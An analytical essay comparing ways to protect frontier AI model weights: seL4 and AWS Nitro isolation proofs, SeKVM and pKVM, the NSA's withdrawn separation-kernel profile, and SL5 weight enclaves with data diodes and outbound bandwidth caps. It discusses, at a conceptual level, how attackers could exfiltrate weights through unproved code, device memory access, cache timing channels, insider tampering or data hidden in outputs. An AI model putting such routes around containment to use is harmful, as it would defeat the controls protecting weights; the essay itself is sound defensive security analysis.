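In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm by the middle of 2026. Gernot Heiser leads research at UNSW Sydney, where the team that created the kernel now works. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, finished the proof slightly late, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced its completion after the end of July. The table combines this announcement with the foundation's *Verified Configurations* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which lists the binary proofs.

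| Processor family | C code matches specification | Binary matches C code | Integrity and confidentiality | Hypervisor mode in the configuration with the most proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | None listed | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | None listed | None listed | No |

Most AI servers use x86, which has the fewest seL4 proofs. 64-bit Arm is more promising because its security proofs cover the hardware support for virtual machines, which an AI company would need to run Linux in its partitions. But the verified Arm configuration is for the Jetson TX2, a small embedded board, and all the proofs apply only to a single processor core. Heiser says work is under way to verify a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core.

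Running seL4 in an unproved configuration gives up much of the benefit. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw in the x86 virtualization code of three earlier releases. A malicious guest, together with the program that manages its virtual machine, could use the flaw to run arbitrary code with the kernel's full privileges, which is the kind of break someone trying to steal weights would look for.

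### Size and cost

The kernel had about 8,500 lines of C when the team first verified it, and now has 10,000 to 12,000. The first proof took 165,000 handwritten lines, and the proofs now total more than a million.

Published figures for the labor differ. Murray and colleagues put the correctness proof at around 25 person-years, and others often quote 20. Heiser's blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* explains that the figure of 20 includes libraries that other projects can reuse, and that the work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. The integrity proof took another 10 person-months, and the confidentiality proof took 51 person-months. Heiser argues that the total is no higher than for traditional high-assurance software, which comes without a proof.

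A frontier AI company could afford any of these sums. The size of the system is a harder limit. According to the blog post, the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the length of the specification, so a specification twice as long needs a proof about four times as long. Verifying a complete operating system this way would therefore be far more expensive. However, people wrote most of these proofs by hand. In seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 says that AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to using formal methods.

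### What the proofs assume

An attacker can bypass a proof's guarantees by making one of its assumptions false, without finding a mistake in the proof itself. The seL4 Foundation lists the assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The table's right-hand column shows what an attacker seeking the model weights would probably gain if each one failed.

| Assumption | What an attacker gains if it fails |
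|---|---|
| The processor and memory behave as the formal model describes | Can alter the kernel's tables by flipping bits in memory, or read data left in a register |
| The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a correct state | Starts with access to the weight-handling partition, or replaces the kernel |
| The assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct | Can crash the machine or disturb another partition |
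| No device misuses direct memory access | Can read the weights straight from memory or overwrite the kernel |
| The integrator set up the partitions correctly | Can use an access right that nobody meant to grant |
| Timing reveals nothing important | Can infer secrets from delays, or receive data from a compromised program beside the weights |

Some of these assumptions have already failed. The July 2026 release fixed two flaws that affected verified Arm configurations. One let a program with enough authority crash the kernel through a cache operation. The other let one guest operating system overwrite another's value in one register, because the kernel did not save and restore that register when it switched between them. Murray and colleagues had warned in 2013 that a port to a new processor might mishandle a register missing from the formal model while the proof still passed. Neither flaw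 would have exposed an AI model's weights, but both were in code that a buyer might have assumed the proofs covered.

The foundation then audited the unproved code in verified configurations for release 17.0.0, and thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the issues it fixed. Its page *seL4 Proofs* says nobody has found a correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, while people have found defects in every class of unproved code. The foundation has an interest in this comparison, but it also publishes the flaws. The pattern is good evidence that the proofs work, and it also shows attackers that the unproved code is the place to look for flaws.

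Direct memory access by the accelerators is the worst problem for an AI host. Systems built on seL4 can confine devices with an IOMMU, but none of the verified configurations covers the IOMMU, so the operator would depend on unproved code and hardware where the accelerators connect. Meier and Liu (2024), in *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, object more broadly that a modern chip is a collection of processors running untrustworthy firmware, and that the proofs' hardware model leaves this out. Heiser's group is working on a clean model for the IOMMU, and Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes work on timing.

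The confidentiality theorem also requires every interrupt except the timer's to be off, so drivers must keep checking their devices for new data instead of waiting for an interrupt. Murray and colleagues note that this is normal for separation kernels. An AI company, however, would have to rework drivers written for ordinary servers.

### How other kernels' proofs compare

Developers have built more than twenty separation kernels, according to the survey *High-Assurance Separation Kernels*, and several have formal proofs of some kind. What differs most is the connection between the thing proved and the code that runs. Murray and colleagues compared seL4 with the closest earlier work:

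| System | What the proof is about | How it connects to the running code |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Specification and C code | Machine-checked proof |
| INTEGRITY-178B | Detailed model, written by hand | Careful informal argument |
| MASK | Low-level design | Manual translation into C |
| Unnamed kernel verified by Constance Heitmeyer and colleagues | Abstract model | Pen-and-paper proof |
| AAMP7, a processor with a separation kernel built in | Detailed model | Manual inspection of the microcode |

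INTEGRITY-178B, the certified kernel, has a machine-checked proof of information flow, but the proof is about a model of the kernel. If a programmer made a mistake in the code that wasn't in the model, the proof would still pass. Someone also has to remember to update the model whenever the code changes. With seL4, the computer detects a mismatch between the model and the code.

The certified kernel's evaluation included hardware tests, an analysis of covert channels and attacks by NSA staff, which check things that seL4's proofs assume. An AI company would do best to combine a proof of the kernel code with an evaluation that concentrates on the proof's assumptions. Certification rules have been slow to allow for this. June Andronick of Proofcraft reports that the draft European standard for operating systems did not originally mention formal verification, so a proved kernel would still have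 needed weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted Andronick's proposals to add it.

### The software inside the partitions

Proving a kernel correct does not make the programs that run on it correct. Suppose the loader that decrypts a model's weights has a bug, and a malformed request makes it send part of the weights to the research tooling over a permitted channel. The weights leak even though the kernel has enforced its policy perfectly. Andronick, one of seL4's developers, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* against assuming that a system is verified because its kernel is. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, told the 2026 seL4 summit that every component can behave exactly as proven while the system as a whole remains unpredictable.

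Heiser replies that the kernel makes the remaining problem small enough to solve. Because programs can interact only through declared channels, engineers can verify one component without studying the others. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group builds on seL4, consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines of code. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Early trials suggest that automated tools can verify pieces of this size. Engineers at Galois have also verified an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed seL4 system, although they had to replace the kernel calls with simplified versions.

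This reply works well for research tooling. Notebooks and schedulers don't need to be verified, however large and buggy they are, if their only path to the weights is through a guard. The reply works less well for the inference engine and the accelerator driver, which handle the weights and are far too large to treat like a 569-line driver. An attacker who took over either one would be inside the weight-handling partition but would still have to get the weights out through the guard. If the company keeps the guard to a few hundred lines, the guard is a realistic candidate for its own proof.

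## The case for cloud hypervisors: AWS Nitro and others

The seL4 proofs for 64-bit Arm cover one core of a small embedded board. In June 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a machine-checked isolation component for Graviton5, its server processor with 192 Arm cores, and enabled it for every Graviton5 customer. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* presents the component as a separation kernel in Rushby's sense.

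Supporters of cloud hypervisors can argue that large clouds now run something close to a separation kernel, on far more machines than avionics makers ever did. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta alone has committed to tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for its work on AI agents. Clouds are also more exposed to hostile code, since anyone with a credit card can rent a virtual machine from AWS and try to attack the one next to it, while few attackers have been able to run their own code on an F-35.

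This argument works well for ordinary servers but is weaker for AI hosts, because AWS has not yet proved the code that manages attached devices such as accelerators, and because the customer has to trust AWS.

### How the Nitro System divides a server

On a traditional cloud server, the software that handles networking, disks and administrators' logins shares the main processor with customers' virtual machines. A flaw in any of that software can expose the virtual machines. AWS launched the Nitro System in 2017 to move most of this work off the main processor. It has used Nitro for every new type of virtual machine on EC2, its service for renting computers, since early 2018.

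AWS moved networking, storage and management to Nitro Cards, small computers inside the server with their own chips and firmware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards handle all of this work. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's only link to AWS's systems for running EC2. A separate security chip on the main board stops the main processors from altering firmware. At power-on, the chip also holds those processors in reset until the Controller has checked the firmware.

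This leaves the Nitro Hypervisor with only a few jobs. It divides cores and memory among virtual machines, starts and stops them when the Controller sends a command, and assigns them devices, including accelerators. It has no network software, general-purpose file system, peripheral device drivers or administrator shell.

Each Nitro card can present itself as many virtual devices, and the hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own, so data moves directly between the virtual machine and the card. The cards encrypt stored data and network traffic, and the keys never leave the cards' memory in plaintext. An attacker who took over the hypervisor would also find it hard to send anything out, because the cards reject any contact the hypervisor initiates and raise an alarm. The attacker could still try to pass stolen data to a virtual machine with its own network connection.

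AWS can replace the running hypervisor without stopping customers' virtual machines, so it can install a fix everywhere during normal operations, without waiting for the re-evaluation that a certified kernel requires. The same mechanism also lets AWS change the trusted code whenever it likes.

### A smaller kernel beneath the hypervisor

Even the reduced hypervisor was too complicated to prove correct. It derives from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves*. It also mixed isolation with scheduling and AWS-specific features. AWS therefore wrote a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, that handles only isolation. AWS announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available six months later.

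The engine runs beneath the older hypervisor with greater privilege. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, what resources they get, when they run and when to move them to another server. But it can no longer access their memory or registers directly, so it has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting.

According to Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025), the engine's main tool is a set of stage-two translation tables. The operating system inside a virtual machine keeps its own table of memory addresses, but the processor has to look up the addresses that system treats as physical in a second, stage-two table to find the real location. Only the engine can change the stage-two tables, and no program in a virtual machine can reach memory that is missing from that machine's stage-two table.

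AWS has published the specification of one request in detail. A virtual machine usually starts with one virtual processor running, and its operating system switches on the others with a call named PSCI_CPU_ON. Suppose a virtual processor mistakenly names itself as the one to switch on:

1. The call transfers control from the virtual machine to the engine.
2. The engine runs several checks for other errors in the request.
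3. It finds that the target is the caller. The caller must already be on, or it could not have made the call.
4. It returns the error code AlreadyOn and changes nothing else.

Even this trivial case has a complex formal specification, which Amazon Science attributes to the depth of AWS's model and to the other error checks the engine must have completed by this point. "Changes nothing else" covers the whole state of the machine, including every other virtual machine. A version of the engine that returned the right error code but also altered another virtual machine's register would fail the proof.

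### What AWS has proved

The models and proofs come to 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 at the announcement. AWS used Isabelle/HOL, the program that also checks the seL4 proofs. A laptop could recheck a version of about 250,000 lines in half an hour, according to Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Isabelle/HOL*, so it is practical for engineers to run the check after every change.

Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four properties:

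- Memory safety: the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should be using.
- Absence of runtime errors: no input makes the engine stop with an error.
- Functional correctness: each verified request does what its specification describes.
- Confidentiality and integrity: nobody without authorization can read or change a virtual machine's private data.

AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about. Each function has a contract, which states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. The proof works backwards from the result to the weakest condition under which the code is safe. For x + y, the sum must fit in the space available for it. The engineers then prove that the contract guarantees this condition. They also prove that every function finishes, so no request can send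 the engine into an endless loop.

For confidentiality, AWS proved a form of noninterference close to seL4's. The theorem exempts information that a virtual machine may deliberately release. Reviewers would need to read the list of exemptions, since a careless entry could permit a leak without invalidating the proof.

The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that by mid-2026 they had verified the main requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests and some of the handling of failed memory accesses. They had not yet verified the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices. An AI host would depend on PCI device management because accelerators normally connect to a server through PCI.

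Saidi also notes that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. Removing the compiler from the trusted computing base would be a large project. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, consider how to prove, down to the binary, that a hypervisor securely contains untrusted AI components. Such a proof would need precise, tested definitions of the processor, Rust, the compiler's intermediate language, and program linking and loading. Researchers have built some of these definitions, but combining them is still a research problem.

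seL4 has no advantage here on the same type of processor, because its team lists no binary proof for 64-bit Arm either. An accidental compiler bug that breaks isolation is a fairly small risk, and AWS tests the engine as well as proving it. But a state might deliberately tamper with the compiler, and a proof about the source code would not detect that.

### Where the engine runs and who can inspect it

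AWS has announced the engine for four instance types (models of rentable virtual machine). M9g and M9gd are general-purpose, and IT Brief UK reports that the compute-optimized C9g and C9gd followed. None of them has an accelerator. Many of AWS's accelerator instances run on Intel or AMD processors, according to AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances*, and the G5g, which pairs a GPU with a Graviton processor, uses an earlier Graviton generation. An AI company could therefore use the engine today to contain research tooling or AI agents that run on ordinary processors, but it could not use the engine on the machines whose accelerators hold the weights.

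Outsiders have only partial access to the evidence. AWS has open-sourced AutoCorrode, the library of proof tools it built for the project, and has written a white paper on the engine's scope and assumptions. Researchers worked through examples from the proofs in a tutorial at PLDI (2026), a programming-languages conference. But at the June release, Saidi said AWS was still planning to give third parties access to the source code and full proofs. By contrast, anyone can download seL4 and its proofs and run the proof checker.

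### SeKVM and pKVM

AWS names SeKVM, a research hypervisor from Columbia University, among its inspirations. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) started from KVM, which together with Linux has more than two million lines of code. They moved everything needed to protect virtual machines into a core of 3,800 lines and treated the rest, including Linux itself, as hostile. The proof took two person-years. *Columbia Engineering Team Builds First Hacker-resistant Cloud Software System* (Evarts, 2021) calls SeKVM the first formally verified system for cloud computing. AWS claims only to be the first to deploy a verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud.

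Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, explain how the untrusted part can manage memory that it may not read:

1. Linux picks a free page of memory and proposes it for a virtual machine.
2. The core checks that no device belonging to Linux or to another virtual machine can reach the page.
3. The core adds the page to the virtual machine's stage-two table and removes it from Linux's table.
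4. When the virtual machine shuts down, the core overwrites the page, forces the new contents out of the processor's cache into main memory, and only then gives the page back to Linux.

The core also controls the IOMMU, so it can give a device directly to a virtual machine while preventing the device from reaching memory outside that virtual machine. The verified seL4 configurations leave the IOMMU out, and AWS has not finished its proof for devices. SeKVM therefore has the most relevant proof of the three for an AI host. However, it is a research prototype for Arm, and its verified versions use Linux 4.18 and 5.4, which are years old.

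The Columbia work also shows how a proof can miss a leak on a machine with many cores. Suppose the hypervisor has to enter page 100 in a virtual machine's table but first writes 101 by mistake, then corrects it. It holds a software lock throughout, so no other part of the hypervisor can read the wrong entry. A proof that covers only the final table would accept this code. But the lock doesn't stop the memory hardware from using the entry. If page 101 belongs to another customer, a program running in the virtual machine on a second core can read that page before the correction.

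Li and colleagues designed their proof to catch such intermediate states. AWS has separately proved its locks correct, but its high-level model for confidentiality represents each request as one indivisible step. An outside reviewer should check how the AWS proof rules out this kind of leak. AWS has promised to explain in later posts how it handles concurrent code.

Google's pKVM (protected KVM) is the hypervisor behind virtual machines on Android phones. The evidence for its security comes from an evaluation under SESIP, a scheme for connected devices. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level* (2025) announced a certificate at Level 5, the scheme's highest level. *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025), from the evaluation laboratory DEKRA, confirms the certificate, which the certification body TrustCB issued. Level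 5 includes the hardest grade of attack testing in Common Criteria, meant to represent skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge.

That is an impressive result for open-source software intended for ordinary phones. However, DEKRA evaluated only the software, so the certificate does not cover the chip it runs on. An AI company could adapt the code for its own servers, but that would be a different version on different hardware, and it would not be certified.

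### How close the approximation is

The table compares these systems with an ordinary hypervisor and with the certified kernels used in aircraft.

| System | Trusted code | Configuration | Treatment of timing | Evidence open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro with the Isolation Engine | A minimal engine, for which AWS's announcements give no line count, plus card and security-chip firmware | Changes as customers come and go | Dedicated cores for most virtual machines; some share a last-level cache | Design papers, proof tools and sample proofs; full code and proofs planned |
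| pKVM | Google's announcement gives no size | Changes as the phone starts and stops virtual machines | Not covered in the announcements | Source code and a certificate |
| SeKVM | 3,800 lines, plus a verified cryptographic library | Changes at runtime | Outside the proof | Papers describing the design and proof |
| Ordinary KVM or Hyper-V | Over 2 million lines for KVM with Linux | Changes at runtime | Fixes added as researchers find new attacks | Source code for KVM; Hyper-V is proprietary |
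| Certified separation kernel, such as PikeOS | A small kernel, plus any drivers and board support that share its privileges | Fixed by the integrator before startup | Fixed time windows; the integrator judges what leakage remains | Certificates and public reports; detailed evidence goes to evaluators and some customers |

A cloud cannot use a fixed configuration because customers start and stop virtual machines all day. The Isolation Engine and SeKVM instead enforce a general rule that no virtual machine may reach another's private memory. Their proofs hold whatever the untrusted hypervisor requests. This is an advantage over avionics practice, where a mistake in the configuration file can break isolation even when the kernel has no flaws.

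But the rule covers only isolation. A separation kernel also enforces a list of permitted flows, such as from the weight-handling partition to a guard and from the guard to the research tooling. On AWS, two virtual machines normally communicate over a network run by the Nitro Cards, and the customer's network settings determine which connections are allowed. The engine's proof does not cover those settings or the cards' firmware, so the customer would need another way to secure the route through the guard.

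An aircraft kernel gives each partition the whole processor for a fixed time, whereas AWS gives most virtual machines their own cores for as long as they run. Dedicated cores suit a 192-core processor much better than a cycle of time windows would. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a c5.4xlarge instance, which gets eight physical cores and 32 GiB of memory that no other customer's virtual machine uses. Virtual machines on the same server therefore cannot spy on each other through the fast caches inside a core, except on the early A1 instance type, where they share the second-level cache.

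Some virtual machines still share the last-level cache, and AWS's cheaper "burstable" instances can take turns on the same core, with the hypervisor clearing leftover state at each switch. A customer can avoid sharing hardware with other customers by renting a whole server, but this doesn't solve an AI company's main problem, because the hostile code is likely to be in its own research tooling. The company would also have to keep that tooling from sharing a cache with the code that handles its model weights on the rented server.

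### The customer who fears the operator

The buyer of a certified kernel runs it on hardware the buyer controls, whereas an AWS customer runs on AWS's hardware, under software that AWS writes and updates. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, by AWS engineer Matt Wilson (2026), states that no mechanism exists for anyone, including AWS staff, to log in to a Nitro host or read a virtual machine's memory, and that AWS has written this restriction into its service terms. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS makes the same promise about data that customers send to accelerators, including NVIDIA GPUs and AWS's own Trainium chips.

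Some outside support for this comes from NCC Group, a security firm that AWS hired in late 2022 to review the design, according to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023). AWS quotes the reviewers as saying that "as a matter of design" they found no gaps that would undermine its claims. The review covered the administrative interfaces and the processes for creating and managing them. It is decent evidence that AWS designed no means of access for its administrators, but the reviewers did not try to break the hypervisor, and the review took place before AWS announced the Isolation Engine.

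The engine reduces what an intruder at AWS could do, because someone who took over the older hypervisor could no longer read customers' memory. But AWS writes the engine, designs the cards and signs the updates. A state that recruited the right employees, or stole the signing keys and reached the update system, might be able to install a version of the engine that copies weights. A proof about the original version would not prevent this.

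AWS offers attestation, but a component of the Nitro System produces the evidence, so attestation is of little use to a customer who suspects AWS itself. AWS also offers enclaves, which are small virtual machines that even the customer's own administrators cannot enter. An AI company could use one to protect its decryption keys from its research staff. But Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) warns that users must still assume the hypervisor "behaves correctly and not maliciously".

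Confidential computing can move some of this trust to a chip maker. AWS encrypts memory on all its recent processors, but only virtual machines that use AMD's SEV-SNP feature have their own memory key. Wilson acknowledges the limits of confidential computing in a slide that reads "Confidential Computing fundamentally requires trust".

An AI company that owns its servers does not have to trust AWS, but its own administrators could still be bribed or coerced. To reduce that risk, it could copy Nitro's use of hosts without a shell or login, management on a separate card, and a log of every administrative command. It would have to develop the cards and their firmware or find a supplier, since pKVM's open code would provide only the hypervisor.

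## The case for separate machines: the NSA's withdrawal and AI weight enclaves

INTEGRITY-178, seL4 and the Nitro System all use software to isolate secrets on one machine from code that may be hostile. Some engineers think a modern server is too complicated for anyone to be sure this isolation works, so secrets as valuable as a frontier model's weights should be kept on their own hardware.

Advocates of separate machines can point to the NSA, which withdrew the Separation Kernel Protection Profile (SKPP) in 2011, four years after publishing it, and stopped supporting the certification of operating systems.

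### Why the NSA withdrew the SKPP

In its notice of withdrawal, the NSA reported difficulties with assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when it applied the SKPP to "complex commodity platforms", meaning mass-market computers. The SKPP's requirements suggest a reason, since each certificate applied to a particular processor card. An aircraft maker can keep using the same card for years, but makers of workstations and servers change their processors and firmware much more often, and every change would have required new evaluation work.

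The hardware was also harder to evaluate. Unlike the certified single-core chips, a typical 2010 workstation had several cores, a graphics processor, complex power management and firmware that ran beneath the operating system. Evaluators would have had to test every part the kernel relied on and search the rest for hidden paths between partitions.

The NSA cited three documents in support of its decision, including a March 2010 paper, "Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations". The agency held that separation kernels were stronger than any other way of separating virtual machines, but that building one on modern commodity hardware was no longer justifiable.

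Rushby (2008), in *Separation and Integration in MILS*, had already described part of the hardware problem. A program in a secret partition can empty the processor's cache to signal a 1, or leave it alone to signal a 0. A program in an unclassified partition that runs next can read the bit by timing its own memory accesses. Caches shared between cores make this worse, and processor temperature can carry signals too. Chip makers add features like shared caches to meet mass-market demand, and kernel developers have to accept them.

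An AI server differs from the certified PowerPC card even more than a 2010 workstation did, so the NSA's objections apply to it at least as strongly. AWS has since proved much of its isolation engine correct on a 192-core processor, which suggests that complexity is less of an obstacle for a company that controls both the chip and the software. But AWS's proofs assume that the hardware is correct, and much of the NSA's concern was about the hardware.

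The NSA stopped supporting the certification of a separation kernel apart from the system around it, and would instead look at the argument and evidence for a whole system in its setting. Aviation Today reports that the agency still supported investment in separation kernels, and in the principle of giving each program only the access it needs, as "sound design choices for security-critical systems". It also told industry to keep consulting the SKPP when building a separation kernel.

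The two main vendors interpreted the withdrawal differently. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO said NIAP considered any protection profile at EAL5 or above inadequate, because security at those levels depends heavily on where a customer deploys the product, which evaluators cannot take into account. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills said the SKPP was still relevant. Each interpretation suits the company offering it, but both are consistent with the NSA's statement.

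A kernel's certificate would settle only a small part of an AI company's security case, since the company would still have to show that the whole host is secure, including the accelerators and their drivers. The NSA's withdrawal also doesn't by itself support using separate machines, because a machine that holds only weights still runs an operating system, and the NSA stopped supporting the certification of operating systems too. Advocates of separate machines have to show that it is easier to establish the security of the whole system when the hostile code runs on other hardware.

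### Rushby's definition in reverse

Rushby's original argument is a good starting point for the case for separate machines. He described the kernel's purpose as "simply" to let a system of separate machines run on one processor. The kernel therefore imitates separate machines to save hardware, and an operator who already has thousands of machines may be able to use real ones instead.

Aircraft makers have a strong reason to prefer simulating separate machines on one processor, because every extra computer on a fighter takes up room and adds weight. According to NSA guidance, developers of embedded systems wanted to process several classification levels on one processor to reduce size, weight and power, or to fit more functions into the same space. But an AI company can put notebooks and job schedulers on a few more ordinary servers without worrying about space or weight.

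Data centers already have some of this layout. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management. It bases the zones on supercomputing centers, where job schedulers run in the management zone and users' interactive shells run in the access zone, away from the machines that do the computing. An operator who wanted physical separation could start by hardening the boundaries between these zones.

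Current practice is still far from strict separation. Guo and Tomlinson describe storage systems that often take in data from outside and may share models with external parties. FAR.AI's talk *Security* mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, where no arrangement of servers would protect them.

Separate machines share no memory, processor cache or scheduler, so an attacker who controls a notebook server must reach the weights over a network or through something else the machines have in common. One possible route is through the baseboard management controller, a small computer on each server's main board that lets administrators control the server remotely. If all the controllers share one management network, it could connect otherwise separate machines. Guo and Tomlinson include these controllers among the threats they analyze.

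Rushby wrote in 2008 that physical separation is the most basic technique but is "seldom feasible for a complete architecture". For the encryption device from the 1981 paper, Rushby thought it plausible to build the cipher unit as separate hardware and run the red side, the black side and the bypass in partitions of one processor.

One difficulty with separate machines is that messages between them can get lost or arrive out of order, so each end needs software to manage a network protocol. If one end is a guard, that software makes the guard larger and harder to verify. Rushby's solution is to have a helper component handle the protocol and pass clean messages to the guard. The link between helper and guard must then be reliable, which is easy if both are partitions on one processor and a separation kernel copies messages between them. A designer who starts with separate machines may therefore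 still want a small separation kernel inside the guard.

### One-way links

Data diodes enforce one-way flow in hardware. An optical diode has a light source at the sending end, a light sensor at the receiving end, and no hardware to send light the other way. An attacker who takes over the computers at both ends still cannot reverse the flow. With an ordinary cable, designers would have to trust the hardware and drivers at each end to keep the traffic one-way.

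The price is that the receiver cannot tell the sender whether a message arrived or whether it is ready for another. A fast sender may overwrite a message that the receiver has only half read. Rushby describes several remedies:

- The link can use a buffer that always holds the latest complete message. This suits sensor readings, where losing an old value does no harm.
- Both ends can follow a fixed timetable, so that the sender never sends more than the receiver can process.
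- The designer can add a return channel for acknowledgments, with a trusted filter that checks each one against a message that was really sent. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump combines such a filter with a diode.

The return channel makes the link reliable, but a compromised receiver can also use it to signal, for example by varying the delay before each acknowledgment. The filter therefore has to limit timing as well as content.

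An inward-pointing data diode works well for delivering weights, code and training data to a protected area, because nothing has to come back. A model that answers questions is harder to protect this way, because its answers have to leave. The operator could install one diode for incoming prompts and another for outgoing answers, which would force every outgoing byte along a known route. But the outgoing diode could also carry pieces of the weights, so the operator would still need to control what leaves or how much.

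### Weight enclaves

The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues applies physical separation to a whole AI company. The company's SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, although it may join several sites over encrypted links. "Weight enclaves" within that network hold every system that reads the weights of a "covered model", which is one the company has decided needs SL5 protection. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Code and requests enter an enclave, and answers leave it, through a controlled connection to the rest of the SL5 network.

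| Work | Where it runs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability on covered models | Weight enclave | Only tested and signed code |
| Experiments that AI models write and run | Wider SL5 network | Confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges |
| Lower-risk models | Wider SL5 network | Ordinary rules of that network |
| Screening of data from outside | Staging area, physically separate from internal systems | Automated checks, with human review of suspicious items |

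Enclave machines run only programs on an approved list, and a program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it is added. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding environments, so a researcher cannot open a notebook on a machine that has the weights in memory. The building must meet rules adapted from those for American intelligence facilities. For example, wireless devices are forbidden, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

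Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose AI models do much of its research. A covered model inside the enclave proposes an experiment, and the experiment's code runs outside, where it has no access to the weights. That code may run in a virtual machine, so even this draft relies on software separation for some purposes, but it keeps physical separation for the weights, the most valuable asset.

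The draft leaves open how much physical separation an enclave needs. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether it should have its own rack, room or building, and how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that protected areas share. A single locked rack in a shared hall would be far easier to adopt than a separate building, but it would share much more with its neighbors.

### The limit on outbound data

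The draft's most distinctive measure is a cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware at the boundary enforces the cap, so software inside cannot raise it. The cap relies on the difference in size between weights, which fill terabytes, and answers, which are mostly short pieces of text. At an illustrative cap of one megabit per second, even an attacker who used the whole link would need about three months to extract one terabyte.

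Separation kernels and hypervisors protect the weights only until someone finds a way through them, whereas the bandwidth cap still works after an attacker has taken over every program in the enclave. The cap is also a simple device that an engineer can test by trying to send data faster than the limit. Thiergart and colleagues add monitoring for unusual traffic and for data hidden inside ordinary-looking messages, but they rely on the cap if the monitoring fails.

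They state the assumption behind it plainly: the weights must be much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If the outputs are too large, the company needs other controls. They suggest several ways to keep outputs small:

- The enclave can strip out the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.
- It can combine results and send only the totals.
- A covered model can send out a high-level plan for an experiment and leave less capable models outside to work out the details.

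The draft gives no figure for the cap because the right figure depends on the size of the model and on how long the company thinks an attacker could go unnoticed. A cap low enough to stop a patient attacker may be too low for a busy research department.

Training across several sites also becomes difficult. Somebody has to carry any transfer above the cap from one enclave to another on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates by disk once a day. They admit that this rule may make distributed training infeasible.

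The cap does not protect small secrets. According to RAND's report on algorithmic insights, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. A decryption key is also small, commonly 32 bytes, and an attacker who already has a copy of the encrypted weight files needs nothing else. The cap therefore has to be combined with key storage that no ordinary program can read, which the draft requires in the accelerators.

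### RAND's inference data centers

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. The design divides the system into strict partitions, connects parts of it with data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for communication between its realms. From the initial concept down to the circuits, designers include only the features the facility needs and use formal methods on the components that require high assurance.

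RAND concludes that such facilities "can be implemented today using proven technologies". This is compatible with its 2024 judgment that SL5 was not yet possible, because the new proposal covers much less than a whole AI company. The proposal leaves out training, and RAND acknowledges that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make the facilities unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so its claim of feasibility rests more on the maturity of the parts than on experience with a complete facility.

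RAND's published summary does not mention a separation kernel or specify whether the partitions are separate machines or compartments on one machine. The proposal is still very close to MILS in its use of minimal components, controlled channels and formal proof where assurance matters most. Supporters of separation kernels could reasonably cite it too, since a small verified kernel would fit into it easily.

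The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a more extreme physical design, a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the model's computation inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no general-purpose software layers, and outsiders could use it only through a minimal interface enforced by hardware. This would remove the host's operating system and drivers from the trusted computing base, but researchers would have only the functions that the designers had thought to include.

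### Work that needs weights and research code together

The main objection to separate machines is that code for fine-tuning and interpretability has to run where the weights are. Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, and often alter them to see what happens.

The enclave can't send the activations to researchers outside, because a cap on outgoing data that is low enough to keep the weights in will also keep the activations in. Take an invented model with 100 layers, each of which produces 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token, or word fragment, of text. That comes to about 3.3 megabytes per token. A million tokens, roughly the length of several novels, would produce 3.3 terabytes, which is as much data as the weights of a large model.

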